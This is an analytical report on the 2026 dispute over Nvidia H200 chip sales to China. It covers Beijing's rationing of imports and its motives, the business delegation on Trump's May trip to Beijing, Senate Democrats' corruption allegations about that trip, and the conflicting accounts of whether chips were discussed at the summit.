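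The same thing happened in March. Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) reported Huang's announcement that Nvidia had purchase orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting H200 production. He told CNBC that both governments had given clearance. But a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis quoted a source at a Chinese company who did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reported that customers who had placed orders later told Nvidia they could not complete them.

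The ministries may have agreed in principle while the NDRC still controlled each purchase, which would make these reports less contradictory than they seem. This explanation fits the division of labour reported in January, though no Chinese official has confirmed it. It would also explain how Nvidia could restart a production line for chips that its customers could not import. Days after the May summit, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company still did not know whether China would allow any H200s in.

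### The terms of July 2026

On 8 July The Information reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to offset a chip shortage. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the preceding weeks that they might soon receive permission, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. A separate source confirmed the plan to Feng.

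Beijing had not settled the total, but it could be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half what the companies had requested earlier in the year. Firms could use the H200s only for training and were to rely on Chinese processors for inference. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that the chips were allowed to process only public data, not sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

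The data restriction probably hinders the companies little as long as they observe the inference restriction. A developer can train a model largely on public text, but a finished model handles whatever its customers type into it. Keeping inference on Chinese chips therefore protects customer data and gives domestic chipmakers a market.

However, the distinction between training and inference is hard to enforce. An H200 can do both, and some training methods have the model generate many answers, which is the same computation as inference, and then adjust the model according to how good those answers are. To enforce the limit, an NDRC official would have to know what a data centre was running and why. BIS has much the same problem with its own conditions.

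The July allowance of 200,000 chips, shared among several companies, would be about a quarter of the 750,000 that ten buyers could take under the US quotas. In total processing performance (TPP), it would equal roughly 88,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips (200,000 × 15,832 ÷ 36,000). The Straits Times reports that a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwells, so the allowance would provide less than a quarter of such a site's raw computing power.

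Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, called this a "just enough" policy and declined to treat it as settled until money and chips changed hands. Some H200s entered in the following months, but Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

### Does China want to develop its own chips?

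Trump told reporters as he left Beijing in May that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". This explanation for Beijing's conduct has the most evidence behind it. Regulators have repeatedly asked buyers why they could not use a Chinese chip, considered making them buy domestic chips alongside H200s, and reserved inference for Chinese processors. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, puts state subsidies for the chip industry at up to $70 billion.

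Chinese chipmakers have benefited. Their AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Revenue at the chip designer Cambricon rose 453% to 6.5 billion yuan, and the company made its first annual profit, Caixin Global's *Nvidia gets license to sell advanced H200 chips to China* (2026) reported. The market share somewhat overstates the chipmakers' progress, because it counts weak and strong chips equally and because both governments kept Nvidia's chips out for part of that year.

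Huawei publishes the specifications of its Ascend chips but not how many it makes. The Ascend 910C's specifications imply a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of the H200's, and it has two-thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950, which Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled for 2026, has a TPP of about 8,000, around half the H200's. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, so it needs to make many of them. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, released the Zhenwu 810E for both training and inference in early 2026. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H200's 141.

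Specifications probably understate the H200's advantage in training, because a large training run also depends on software and on how well thousands of chips exchange data. Goel (2026) reported in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that most Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips for training while moving inference to domestic ones. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes China's limited chip production to the bans on selling it Western chipmaking equipment, which restrict both the quality and the quantity of the chips its factories can produce.

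The resulting shortage is the main evidence that Trump's explanation is incomplete. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. A ban would protect the member companies of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, but its vice chairman, Wei Shaojun, has said that importing advanced chips can ease the pressure on AI research, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

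Beijing has refused Nvidia chips where it believes Chinese chips are good enough, but has admitted small numbers for training, for which it knows it still needs them. If it cared only about its chipmakers, it would have kept the H200 out entirely. Trump's explanation is therefore right about the main motive, but since January the policy has looked more like rationing than the simple refusal he makes it sound like.

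However, Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export rules. If Beijing admits these cards in such numbers, it is probably not reserving sales of weaker chips for domestic manufacturers. But the orders may not lead to deliveries, since the H200 orders of December 2025 were also huge and few of those chips reached the mainland.

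### Fear of a later cut-off

Chinese commentators often argue that Washington could withdraw the H200 as suddenly as it withdrew the H20 in April 2025. Wang and Delach cite a December 2025 commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, which argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic US policy had destroyed. Their review documents this fear well among writers close to the government, and it is a safe inference that the fear also influenced the officials who decide on purchases.

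A buyer who fears a future ban might reasonably stockpile H200s rather than refuse them, since the chips would keep working after it. Software provides a stronger argument for refusing. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its programming platform, and moving those programs to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and money. The more Chinese laboratories build on CUDA, the more a later cut-off would hurt them. Lutnick described much the same mechanism from the American side in his "addicted" remark, so Chinese officials did not have to guess at it.

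### Suspicion of hidden access

The security concern is the best documented of the alternatives, because the CAC stated it publicly. Ten days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. US policy gave the suspicion some basis. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks. None of this shows that the H20 or H200 contains a backdoor, and the CAC has published no evidence of one.

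Security concerns explain Beijing's plan to keep H200s away from the military and critical infrastructure, and the July restriction limiting them to public data. They do not explain why a commercial laboratory that trains on public data should have 10,000 H200s rather than 50,000, or why regulators asked for a ratio of Chinese chips to Nvidia ones. Protecting the domestic industry is a better explanation for both.

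### Objections to the American conditions

The Fudan University analysis argues that the American testing requirement and 25% charge make China more fearful of tampering, and that accepting them could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. It also accuses American officials of blaming Chinese buyers for delays that US procedures helped cause. That accusation has some merit for early 2026, when the State Department pushed for tighter terms and a security review held up licences.

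However, the document comes from a university centre, and the government has been less specific. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said in July that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of economic issues. The order of events also suggests that the American conditions were not a main cause. The CAC told firms to stop ordering H20s in July 2025, before Washington announced that it would take a share of the revenue from that chip. Beijing began admitting some H200s in the summer of 2026, while the laboratory tests and the tariff still applied. The conditions may have made Beijing more reluctant, but they did not stop it from accepting the chips when it wanted to.

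Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, suggested in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, might also make the deal harder for Beijing to accept. This is his inference, and none of the reported instructions to companies mention Taiwan.

### Holding out for Blackwell

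Beijing might also have refused the H200 to get something better, but the evidence for this is thin. In August 2025 some Chinese buyers were waiting to see whether Washington would release a cut-down Blackwell chip, but they were companies choosing what to order, not officials negotiating. In its report on the customs order in January 2026, Reuters raised the possibility of a bargaining tactic but found no evidence either way.

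Beijing's known priorities suggest that it is not bargaining for Blackwell chips. China's commerce ministry denied in 2025 that it had asked for the H20's release. After the summit, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer treated looser US chip controls as a top priority, partly because the controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. If Beijing were bargaining for Blackwell, it would presumably have given the controls more emphasis.

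### A split among officials

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing for DigiChina, attributed the delays to an argument inside the Chinese government between "security hawks", who would accept American chips only as a stopgap, and "development boosters", who want AI companies to have the computing power they need. The theory would explain why the instructions in January changed so often. But the evidence for it is indirect, since officials who agreed on the aims but had not worked out the details could have caused the same confusion.

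The two camps do not correspond neatly to agencies either. The NDRC is responsible for economic development, but it has long pressed for self-reliance in chips. In 2025 it went further than the CAC by asking firms to stop buying any Nvidia products. The industry ministry joined that campaign, then approved H200 purchases five months later. If there is a split, it is probably within agencies as well as between them. The July terms look like a compromise both camps could accept, because the laboratories get some Nvidia chips for training while customers' data stays on Chinese chips.

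## The executives who travelled with Trump

By May 2026 the main obstacle to H200 sales was in Beijing, but the White House at first left Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, off the list of business leaders travelling there with Trump. Trump phoned to invite him two days before the summit. Seventeen executives went, seven of them from technology companies.

| Sector | Executives |
|---|---|
| Technology | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (Tesla and SpaceX), Tim Cook (Apple), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Dina Powell McCormick (Meta), Jim Anderson (Coherent) |
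| Finance | Larry Fink (BlackRock), Stephen Schwarzman (Blackstone), Jane Fraser (Citigroup), David Solomon (Goldman Sachs), Michael Miebach (Mastercard), Ryan McInerney (Visa) |
| Aerospace | Kelly Ortberg (Boeing), Larry Culp (GE Aerospace) |
| Biotechnology | Jacob Thaysen (Illumina) |
| Agriculture | Brian Sikes (Cargill) |

Published counts of the executives range from 16 to 18. The White House released its list on Monday 11 May, and Semafor printed it in full. It had 17 names, including Chuck Robbins of the network-equipment maker Cisco but not Huang. Cisco then announced that Robbins could not go. *Chief executives to accompany Trump to China* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, lists the remaining 16. Huang's late addition brought the number back to 17. Lists that include both Huang and Robbins, such as the one in Emirates 24/7's *Apple, Boeing, Citi, Tesla, Meta executives to join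 Trump's China trip* (2026), have 18 names.

Trump told Xi that he had asked "the top 30 in the world", that all of them had accepted, and that he had wanted only the head of each company, according to a transcript of the opening remarks (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing*, 2026). But Robbins had declined, and Meta had sent its president, Powell McCormick, instead of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The delegation was also smaller than the one Trump took to Beijing in 2017, which had 27 executives (Feng and Ji, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump's trip to China at last minute*, 2026).

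### Huang's late invitation

Semafor reported that Huang had been on an early draft of the invitation list. The administration indicated that it had dropped him because chips were not on the formal agenda, which centred on aircraft and farm goods. Semafor suggested that he was also dropped because Nvidia's position between the two governments had become a political liability. Huang had said the week before that he would go "if invited".

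On Tuesday 12 May Trump saw press coverage of Huang's absence and called him, according to a source cited in RTHK's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang joins Trump on China visit* (2026). Huang travelled to Alaska and boarded Air Force One when it stopped in Anchorage to refuel. That night Trump posted that Huang was on the plane with him and that CNBC had "incorrectly reported" that Huang was not invited, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump on Air Force One* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that a White House spokesman attributed the change to scheduling.

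Trump's post does not refute the earlier reports, because Huang could have had no invitation on Monday, as a person familiar with his plans had said, and still have been on the plane on Tuesday night. The spokesman's explanation also fits poorly with the reasons the administration had just given for leaving Huang out.

Feng and Ji reported that Huang's initial absence had fuelled speculation that Washington had little interest in relaxing its export controls further. His arrival then raised hopes of a breakthrough on the H200. If Trump changed his mind because of the news coverage, neither Huang's absence nor his arrival was a reliable sign of US policy on chip exports.

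### What the delegation was for

American presidents have often involved executives in trips abroad. CBS News' *Why are so many U.S. CEOs in China with Trump* cites Bill Clinton's visit to India in 2000 and Barack Obama's in 2015. The main benefit for a company is that its executive can meet the minister or regulator who is holding up an application, shortly after that official has seen the two presidents being friendly.

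Several executives met Chinese officials in Beijing. Fraser met the chairman of China's securities regulator while Citigroup was still waiting for a decision on a brokerage licence it had applied for in 2023. Reuters reported that the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met the heads of Visa, Cargill and Qualcomm.

A source told Reuters that to join the trip, a company needed a "tangible ask" that could lead to a concrete outcome or a handshake deal (*US CEOs seek China business gains from Trump-Xi summit*). Another source said companies cared less about announcements than about speeding up existing talks with Chinese regulators. Both accounts are plausible because the companies wanted very different things. Boeing could announce an order from the summit, while Citigroup could only hope that its application would move faster.

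The guest list also reflected what Washington wanted. Boeing and Cargill were there because China might buy aircraft and farm goods. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group told Reuters that most of the others had come to press for supplies of critical inputs. The White House left out US carmakers, which want to keep Chinese competitors out of the American market and would have complicated a message about open trade.

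Bringing these companies also had a disadvantage for Washington. Most of them need Chinese customers, factories or materials, so Xi could see from the guest list which American businesses would suffer if relations worsened. Those businesses have good reason to lobby Washington for stable relations with China. Mealha (2026), in *Xi Jinping vows to 'open door wider' to US firms*, argues that hosting the executives also let Chinese leaders project confidence at a time of slowing growth.

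The announced value of deals is a poor guide to what such a trip achieves. Companies announced $250 billion of agreements during Trump's 2017 visit, but one of the largest, a Chinese plan to invest nearly $84 billion in West Virginia, came to nothing. The most concrete result in 2026 was for Boeing. Trump said China had agreed to buy 200 jets, fewer than the 300 it ordered in 2017 and well short of the 500 expected.

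### The meeting with Xi

The executives joined part of the presidents' talks in the Great Hall of the People on the morning of 14 May, standing behind Trump's cabinet. Trump had already told Xi that the executives had come to "pay respects to you and to China" and looked forward to doing business.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Trump introduced the executives to Xi one by one (*Xi meets U.S. entrepreneurs accompanying Trump on China visit*, 2026). Cao wrote in the state-run China Daily that Trump asked each of them to introduce themselves (*President pledges to open nation's door wider to businesses*, 2026). Xinhua reported their remarks only collectively, saying that they valued the Chinese market and hoped to expand their business there. Neither account mentions an executive raising a specific problem, and a round of introductions would have left little time for one.

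Xi told the executives that American companies were deeply involved in China's "reform and opening up" and that both sides had benefited. He said China's door would only open wider and that US companies would have even broader prospects there, but this pledge contained no commitments that a company could measure. Trump had promised that his first request would be for Xi to "open up" China to the executives. Gan and Liu, in *Xi tells US CEOs accompanying Trump that China will open up more*, write that Xi's words appeared to be a response to Trump, but they also note that senior Chinese officials often make this pledge.

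Musk told reporters that the meetings were "wonderful", Cook gave a thumbs-up, and Huang said that Xi and Trump "were incredible".

Premier Li Qiang, who heads the Chinese government, met separately with the executives that afternoon. He promised to listen to foreign companies' concerns and help solve their difficulties, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier meets representatives of U.S. business community* (2026). His promise was closer to what the companies wanted, but still general. Mealha reports that supply chains, electric vehicles and semiconductor policy came up in the executives' talks with Chinese officials, but Xinhua mentions none of these.

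### Nvidia

Nvidia had the most obvious reason to be in Beijing. China once provided 13% of its revenue, and Huang said at the end of 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from a peak of 95% to zero (Desmarais, 2026, *These are tech titans in Beijing with Trump*). Huang was also a member of the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

He left without a breakthrough on the H200. Reuters asked him about it repeatedly, and he answered only on the Friday, saying, "I love China, had a great time" (*America's most powerful CEOs don't have much to show*, 2026).

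The same day, the heads of the NDRC, which rules on H200 purchases, met the chief executives of Boeing and GE Aerospace. Huang walked around central Beijing, tried the local food and posed for pictures with fans. He had attended the group meeting with Li the day before, but Baptista and Pan list no separate meeting between him and a Chinese ministry or regulator. This matches the White House's original plan to prioritize aircraft over chips.

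### Tesla and SpaceX

Musk depends on China for both production and sales. Tesla's Shanghai factory delivered 213,000 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, up 23.5% from a year earlier and nearly 60% of the company's worldwide total, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Caixin's *What's at Stake for the U.S. Executives on Trump's China Trip* (2026) gives a higher figure, 237,000, but reports a 12% fall.

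Musk needed two decisions from Beijing. Tesla wanted to buy $2.9 billion of Chinese equipment for making solar panels. At least one supplier was seeking an export permit while the government considered restricting such sales. Caixin links the purchase to Musk's plans for large US solar factories, which would serve both SpaceX and Tesla. The summit produced no decision on the equipment.

Tesla also wanted permission to offer its most advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, more widely. The system can steer, change lanes and turn at junctions, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Musk had been predicting Chinese approval since 2024.

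A week after the summit, Tesla included China in a list of ten markets where Full Self-Driving was available. The Next Web's *Tesla finally launched FSD in China* (2026) found it unclear whether ordinary customers could use it or whether regulators had approved anything. According to Caixin's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update Revives China Rollout Speculation* (2026), the Chinese version was still more limited than the North American one. Lambert's *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* (2026) noted that by August, Tesla's list had grown to 12 markets and no longer included China.

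The real advance came on 4 December, when Tesla announced an assisted-driving upgrade for some models in China. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) called it a major step in a long-delayed effort. The Chinese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* that the package costs 64,000 yuan (about $9,400), still requires a supervising driver, and cannot yet take a car through a motorway toll station.

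The summit may have helped, but there is little evidence that it did. Tesla had been preparing since at least 2021, when it opened a data centre in Shanghai to keep Chinese drivers' data in the country. It released a limited version of the system in February 2025. Before the summit, its finance chief was already aiming for approval in the third quarter of 2026, so the upgrade arrived later than Tesla had hoped.

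Musk also has a larger personal following in China than the other executives, except perhaps Huang. At the state banquet, Lei Jun, the head of rival carmaker Xiaomi, took a selfie with Musk that spread widely online, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun takes selfie with Musk goes viral online*.

### Apple

Cook went mainly to protect Apple's existing business in China. According to CGTN, Apple's sales in Greater China rose 28% year on year to $20.5 billion in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, which was 18.4% of its total revenue. Apple also relies on Foxconn and other manufacturers with factories in China to make most of its products.

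Both governments could hurt that business. Trump's tariffs applied to some iPhones made in China, although Cook had limited the damage by supplying US customers from India and promising to invest $600 billion in the United States. *Who was on Trump's plane to China?* (Chapman, 2026) describes the political diplomacy this took. In China, Apple faced lawsuits over its commissions on app sales, and it changed its rates in March after talks with regulators, according to Caixin.

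NDTV summed up Apple's request as regulatory stability. Apple announced nothing, but a company that mostly wants things to stay as they are can benefit from a calm summit anyway. John Ternus was due to replace Cook as chief executive on 1 September, so this was probably Cook's last visit to China in that role.

### Qualcomm, Micron, Meta and Coherent

Qualcomm sells processors to Chinese phone makers, collects fees for its patents, and wants to sell more chips for cars. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of the company in October 2025, shortly before Beijing promised under the trade truce to end its investigations of US semiconductor firms. Amon's meeting with the commerce minister gave Qualcomm better access than most of the technology companies got, but the Chinese government published no details of their discussion.

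Micron makes memory chips, and a 2023 Chinese ban still kept its products out of China's critical infrastructure. China's share of Micron's revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 7.1% in 2025, according to Caixin, even as the company invested more than 4.3 billion yuan ($632 million) in a plant in Xi'an. US export controls also limit what Micron can sell in China.

Meta's problem was more recent. On 27 April the NDRC had ordered it to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins that it had bought for more than $2 billion. Meta also earns money from Chinese companies that advertise to foreign customers on Facebook and Instagram. Powell McCormick was a natural choice to represent Meta because she had advised Trump in his first term.

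Coherent, which makes optical components, depends more on Chinese materials than on Chinese customers. China controls exports of indium, a metal used in high-performance optical chips. The White House did not list indium among the materials for which China promised general licences under the truce.

Reuters reviewed the summit's results on 17 May and mentioned no gain for any of these four companies. Some executives planned to stay for further meetings, so an agreement could still have followed.

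### The charge that executives bought access

Musk and Huang flew to Beijing with Trump on Air Force One. John Owen, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, told CBS News that a seat on the plane was very valuable but that "the potential for corruption is also present".

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, went much further. On 27 May the committee's Democratic staff published *President Trump's Trip to China*, a report prepared for her that calls the visit "a corruption tour disguised as diplomacy". The report is on the committee's website, but it is not a finding of the committee, which has a Republican majority.

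The staff list what eight executives or their companies had given to Trump's political campaigns, his inauguration fund or his planned White House ballroom. They also list Trump's purchases of shares in the same companies, taken from his financial disclosures. Nvidia gave to both the inauguration and the ballroom, and Trump bought between $1 million and $5 million of its shares. The figures for Apple are the same.

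*Warren Releases New Report* (2026), a Senate Banking Committee press release by Warren's staff, describes this as "pay-to-play" and alleges that nearly every executive on the trip had donated. The report documents donations for only eight of the 17.

Huang's case fits poorly with the claim that donations bought seats on the trip, because the White House left him off the list after Nvidia had donated twice. Nvidia's inauguration donation also did not stop the administration from halting H20 sales in April 2025. The staff also describe Huang's goal in China as US approval for chip sales, but by the time of the trip he largely had that and still needed Beijing's approval.

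Their case is stronger on the US licences. Nvidia's ballroom donation became public in October 2025, and Trump announced his H200 decision less than six weeks later. The timing suggests a link, though Trump had already reversed himself on the H20 in July. The share purchases raise a conflict of interest even if the donations had no influence. Trump bought the Nvidia shares in early 2026, around the time his administration was opening the way for H200 sales, so he stood to gain from his own policy.

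Neither the report nor the press release includes a response from the White House or Nvidia. The White House and Nvidia had explained the trip differently two weeks earlier. Nvidia said Huang was attending at Trump's invitation "to support America and the administration's goals". The White House said the talks the executives joined had covered wider access to China for American businesses and more Chinese investment in the United States.

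## What was said about chips in Beijing

Neither government announced anything about the H200 after the summit. Public information about whether the presidents discussed it comes mainly from remarks by two Americans on 15 May. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not talked about chip export controls at their meeting. Later that day, on the flight home, Trump said the H200 had come up.

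### 13 and 14 May

In April, Semafor's Liz Hoffman asked Greer whether export controls would be on the table in Beijing, and he answered "No". He said the Chinese "always raise these things", but that the US government makes such decisions itself, on national-security grounds (Semafor's *Greer* (2026)).

Expectations rose anyway. On 12 May, Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* cited a Reuters report that investors were watching for talks on chip controls. Huang then joined the trip, and Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* raised the possibility of a deal to end the H200 impasse.

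On 13 May, the day before the presidents met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in South Korea to prepare the economic agenda. Bessent told CNBC (2026) the next day that they had discussed purchases, some Chinese concerns and two new boards for trade and investment. When asked about the report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, he said, "This is news to me," and called it a Commerce Department matter. He may have been dodging the question, but if he did not know about the licences, H200 purchases were probably not on the agenda he had just negotiated.

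Trump told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he had proposed the executives' meeting with Xi on the spot, before the 14 May talks began, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview. He said the executives "each spoke a little bit and introduced themselves". Greer described a more substantial exchange, saying that 15 to 17 chief executives had spoken about their companies' issues, as Chen, Lawder and colleagues reported for Reuters.

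By either account, Huang had a chance to mention the H200 to Xi, but he apparently did not. On 18 May he said he had not talked to the Chinese directly about selling them the chip, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US* (2026).

Trump told Hannity that he had asked the Chinese about letting Visa operate in China. He did not mention making a similar request for Nvidia, though Hannity did not ask him about chips.

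### Greer's account

Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026), a short note on Greer's television interview, is timestamped 08:13 on Friday, Beijing time. Greer first said that chip export controls were "not a major topic" at the bilateral meeting, which could mean they came up briefly, but he then said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting."

He said that whether to allow H200 imports was a "sovereign decision" for China. He called the US controls "fluid" and said they depended on the threats Washington saw, what was for sale worldwide and what the Chinese could already do. He said the US decision on the H200 had weighed national security against the benefits of selling abroad.

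Greer thus treated export restrictions as Washington's decision and imports as Beijing's. On that view, the two governments have little to negotiate about chips. The administration had been less strict about keeping chips out of negotiations in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it had allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip as part of a deal over magnets.

### Trump's account

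Trump was unusually quiet with reporters in Beijing, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from Trump's trip to China* (2026). But he took questions for about half an hour on Air Force One on the way to a refuelling stop in Alaska (Washington Examiner's *Trump leaves China without making a 'determination' on Taiwan arms sale* (2026)).

The fullest record is Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of that session. A reporter asked whether advanced chips like the H200 had come up. Trump's answer changed as he gave it:

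- He began, "It didn't come up."
- He praised Huang, and said that Nvidia had much better chips but that the H200 was good and China needed it.
- He then said, "And so yeah, it came up."
- He added that "we haven't budged", and that the Chinese "chose not to" because they wanted to try to develop their own.
- He finished by repeating that it had come up and saying, "I think something could happen on that."

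News reports were more definite than the transcript. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Trump said the topic had come up in his meetings with Xi. In the transcript, the reporter's question breaks off at the word "with", and the only person Trump names in his answer is Huang. He probably meant the talks with Xi, since he went straight on to what the Chinese had chosen. But he did not say who had raised the H200, when, or how Xi had responded. "We haven't budged" is also hard to interpret, because the US had already approved the sales. He may have meant the better chips he had just mentioned, which US rules still barred.

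### Whether the two accounts conflict

Greer denied that the US and China had discussed the export controls, while Trump was talking about chip purchases, which are a separate matter. Loosening the controls, for example by letting Blackwell chips into China, would take a decision in Washington. Licensed Chinese firms can buy H200s under the existing US rules, but they lack Beijing's permission.

They may also have been describing different conversations. Greer spoke before the second day's talks and referred to a single bilateral meeting. Later on Friday, Xi received Trump at Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound (photograph, Xinhua, 2026), and the two had lunch there.

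There had also been a state banquet on Thursday night. Trump told Bret Baier of Fox News the next morning that he and Xi had talked "the whole night" about Taiwan and had also discussed which country led in AI (Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026)). Chips could easily have come up in that conversation, and Greer might not have heard it. Baier did not ask about the H200, and Trump mentioned chips only when discussing Taiwan, whose chipmakers he wanted to move to the United States.

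Greer and Trump can both be right if, as seems most likely, someone mentioned the H200 briefly and nobody negotiated over it. Trump also contradicted himself, which is harder to reconcile than his difference with Greer and is a reason not to give his account much weight.

Some later accounts broadened Greer's statement. Huld (2026), in *The Xi-Trump Summit*, wrote that Greer had confirmed that the two sides did not discuss chip controls at "the meetings", in the plural. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has him saying that there were no such discussions, without limiting this to one meeting. Greer spoke at 08:13 on Friday, before the presidents' lunch, so he could not have known what they would say there.

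### The two governments' statements on trade

China's commerce ministry published its list of results on Saturday 16 May. The ministry called them initial and said the two sides were still working out details, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. achieve positive outcomes in economic, trade consultations* (2026). On Sunday the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which is more specific about what China would buy.

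| Subject | Chinese commerce ministry, 16 May | White House, 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | China will buy US aircraft (no number); the US guarantees supplies of engines and parts | China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft; no mention of a supply guarantee |
| Farm goods | Each side will work on the other's complaints, including US beef and poultry and Chinese dairy and seafood | China will buy at least $17 billion a year through 2028 (prorated for 2026), on top of soybeans; it renewed listings for over 400 beef facilities and resumed some poultry imports |
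| Tariffs | Agreement in principle on cuts of equal scale | No mention |
| New bodies | A trade council and an investment council | A Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment |
| Rare earths | No mention | China will address US concerns about shortages and about limits on sales of processing equipment |
| AI chips | No mention | No mention |

On 20 May the ministry confirmed the 200 aircraft and said the proposed tariff cuts would cover at least $30 billion of goods on each side, CGTN (2026) reported. On rare earths it said only that China reviews export licence applications for compliance and civilian use, which is much less than the White House had claimed. It did not confirm the $17 billion of farm purchases, according to Huld, and it still did not mention chips.

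Trump told reporters on the plane that China might buy up to 750 Boeings if the first 200 went well, and that the order included 400 to 450 General Electric engines. Neither government's statement includes those figures. The White House did name indium among the minerals whose shortages China would address, which could help Coherent.

### The Board of Trade

The White House called the two boards the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Greer said Washington and Beijing had handled trade problems case by case, and he thought a permanent forum would work better. He envisioned the Board of Trade covering US exports such as farm goods, energy, Boeing aircraft and medical devices, and imports such as consumer goods and low-tech items. He said "the most high-tech stuff" and goods with military uses were "national security issues" instead (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret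 Brennan," May 17, 2026*, 2026).

Bessent had said on 14 May that the board's first task would be for each side to choose about $30 billion of goods for lower tariffs. The United States would choose things it does not want to make itself, such as fireworks. Greer planned to ask the American public for comments before negotiating the choice of goods with China, according to a collection of his remarks published by his office, USTR.

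The H200 falls outside this arrangement because the United States controls its export on national-security grounds. Even if the board works well, it gives Nvidia no forum for its problem selling the H200.

The talks did not separate ordinary trade from national security as cleanly as Greer suggested. China asked for a guaranteed supply of aircraft engines and parts, which are advanced technology, and Greer confirmed on CBS that it wanted regular access to spare parts to keep its fleets flying. Washington pressed China over Chinese export controls on rare earths. So the two governments bargained over access to strategic goods in Beijing, but they published nothing about the American controls on chips.

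### What the silence can show

The omission of chips does not prove that nobody raised them, because each government also left out a subject that was certainly under discussion. The White House omitted tariff cuts, as RANE's *U.S.-China Trade Deal Details Confirmed Following Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) pointed out, although Bessent had talked about them on television three days earlier. The Chinese ministry at first omitted rare earths. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to keep its flexibility and leverage. Each side seems to have left out what it had conceded or might have to concede.

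The White House's silence on H200s is better evidence that Trump did not come home with a Chinese promise to admit them. The White House mentioned even poultry from states free of bird flu, so it would hardly have left out a breakthrough for Nvidia. Trump had personally invited Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's sales would bring in a 25% duty.

The public remarks about chips at the summit reveal little about what Beijing intended. In January, Chinese officials had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s without publishing anything, so they could have been planning to let some in without telling Washington. Trump's remark that "something could happen" may reflect a hint from Xi, or only Trump's usual optimism about deals.

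### Why Beijing apparently did not press for looser controls

Analysts had good reasons to expect a request on chips, since China had spent years asking Washington to relax its controls and its AI companies were short of computing power. Hunnicutt reported for Reuters that many of these companies had been rationing users' access to their models and that Chinese chip factories were struggling to raise output. Brookings' *Five things to watch as Trump goes to Beijing* listed relaxing the US controls "or at least preventing the further tightening" of them among China's priorities. The Strategist's *Mr Trump goes to Beijing* (2026) also included semiconductor controls among the expected topics. CSIS's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing* listed a more stable relationship with Washington, and especially more predictable tariffs, as China's first priority.

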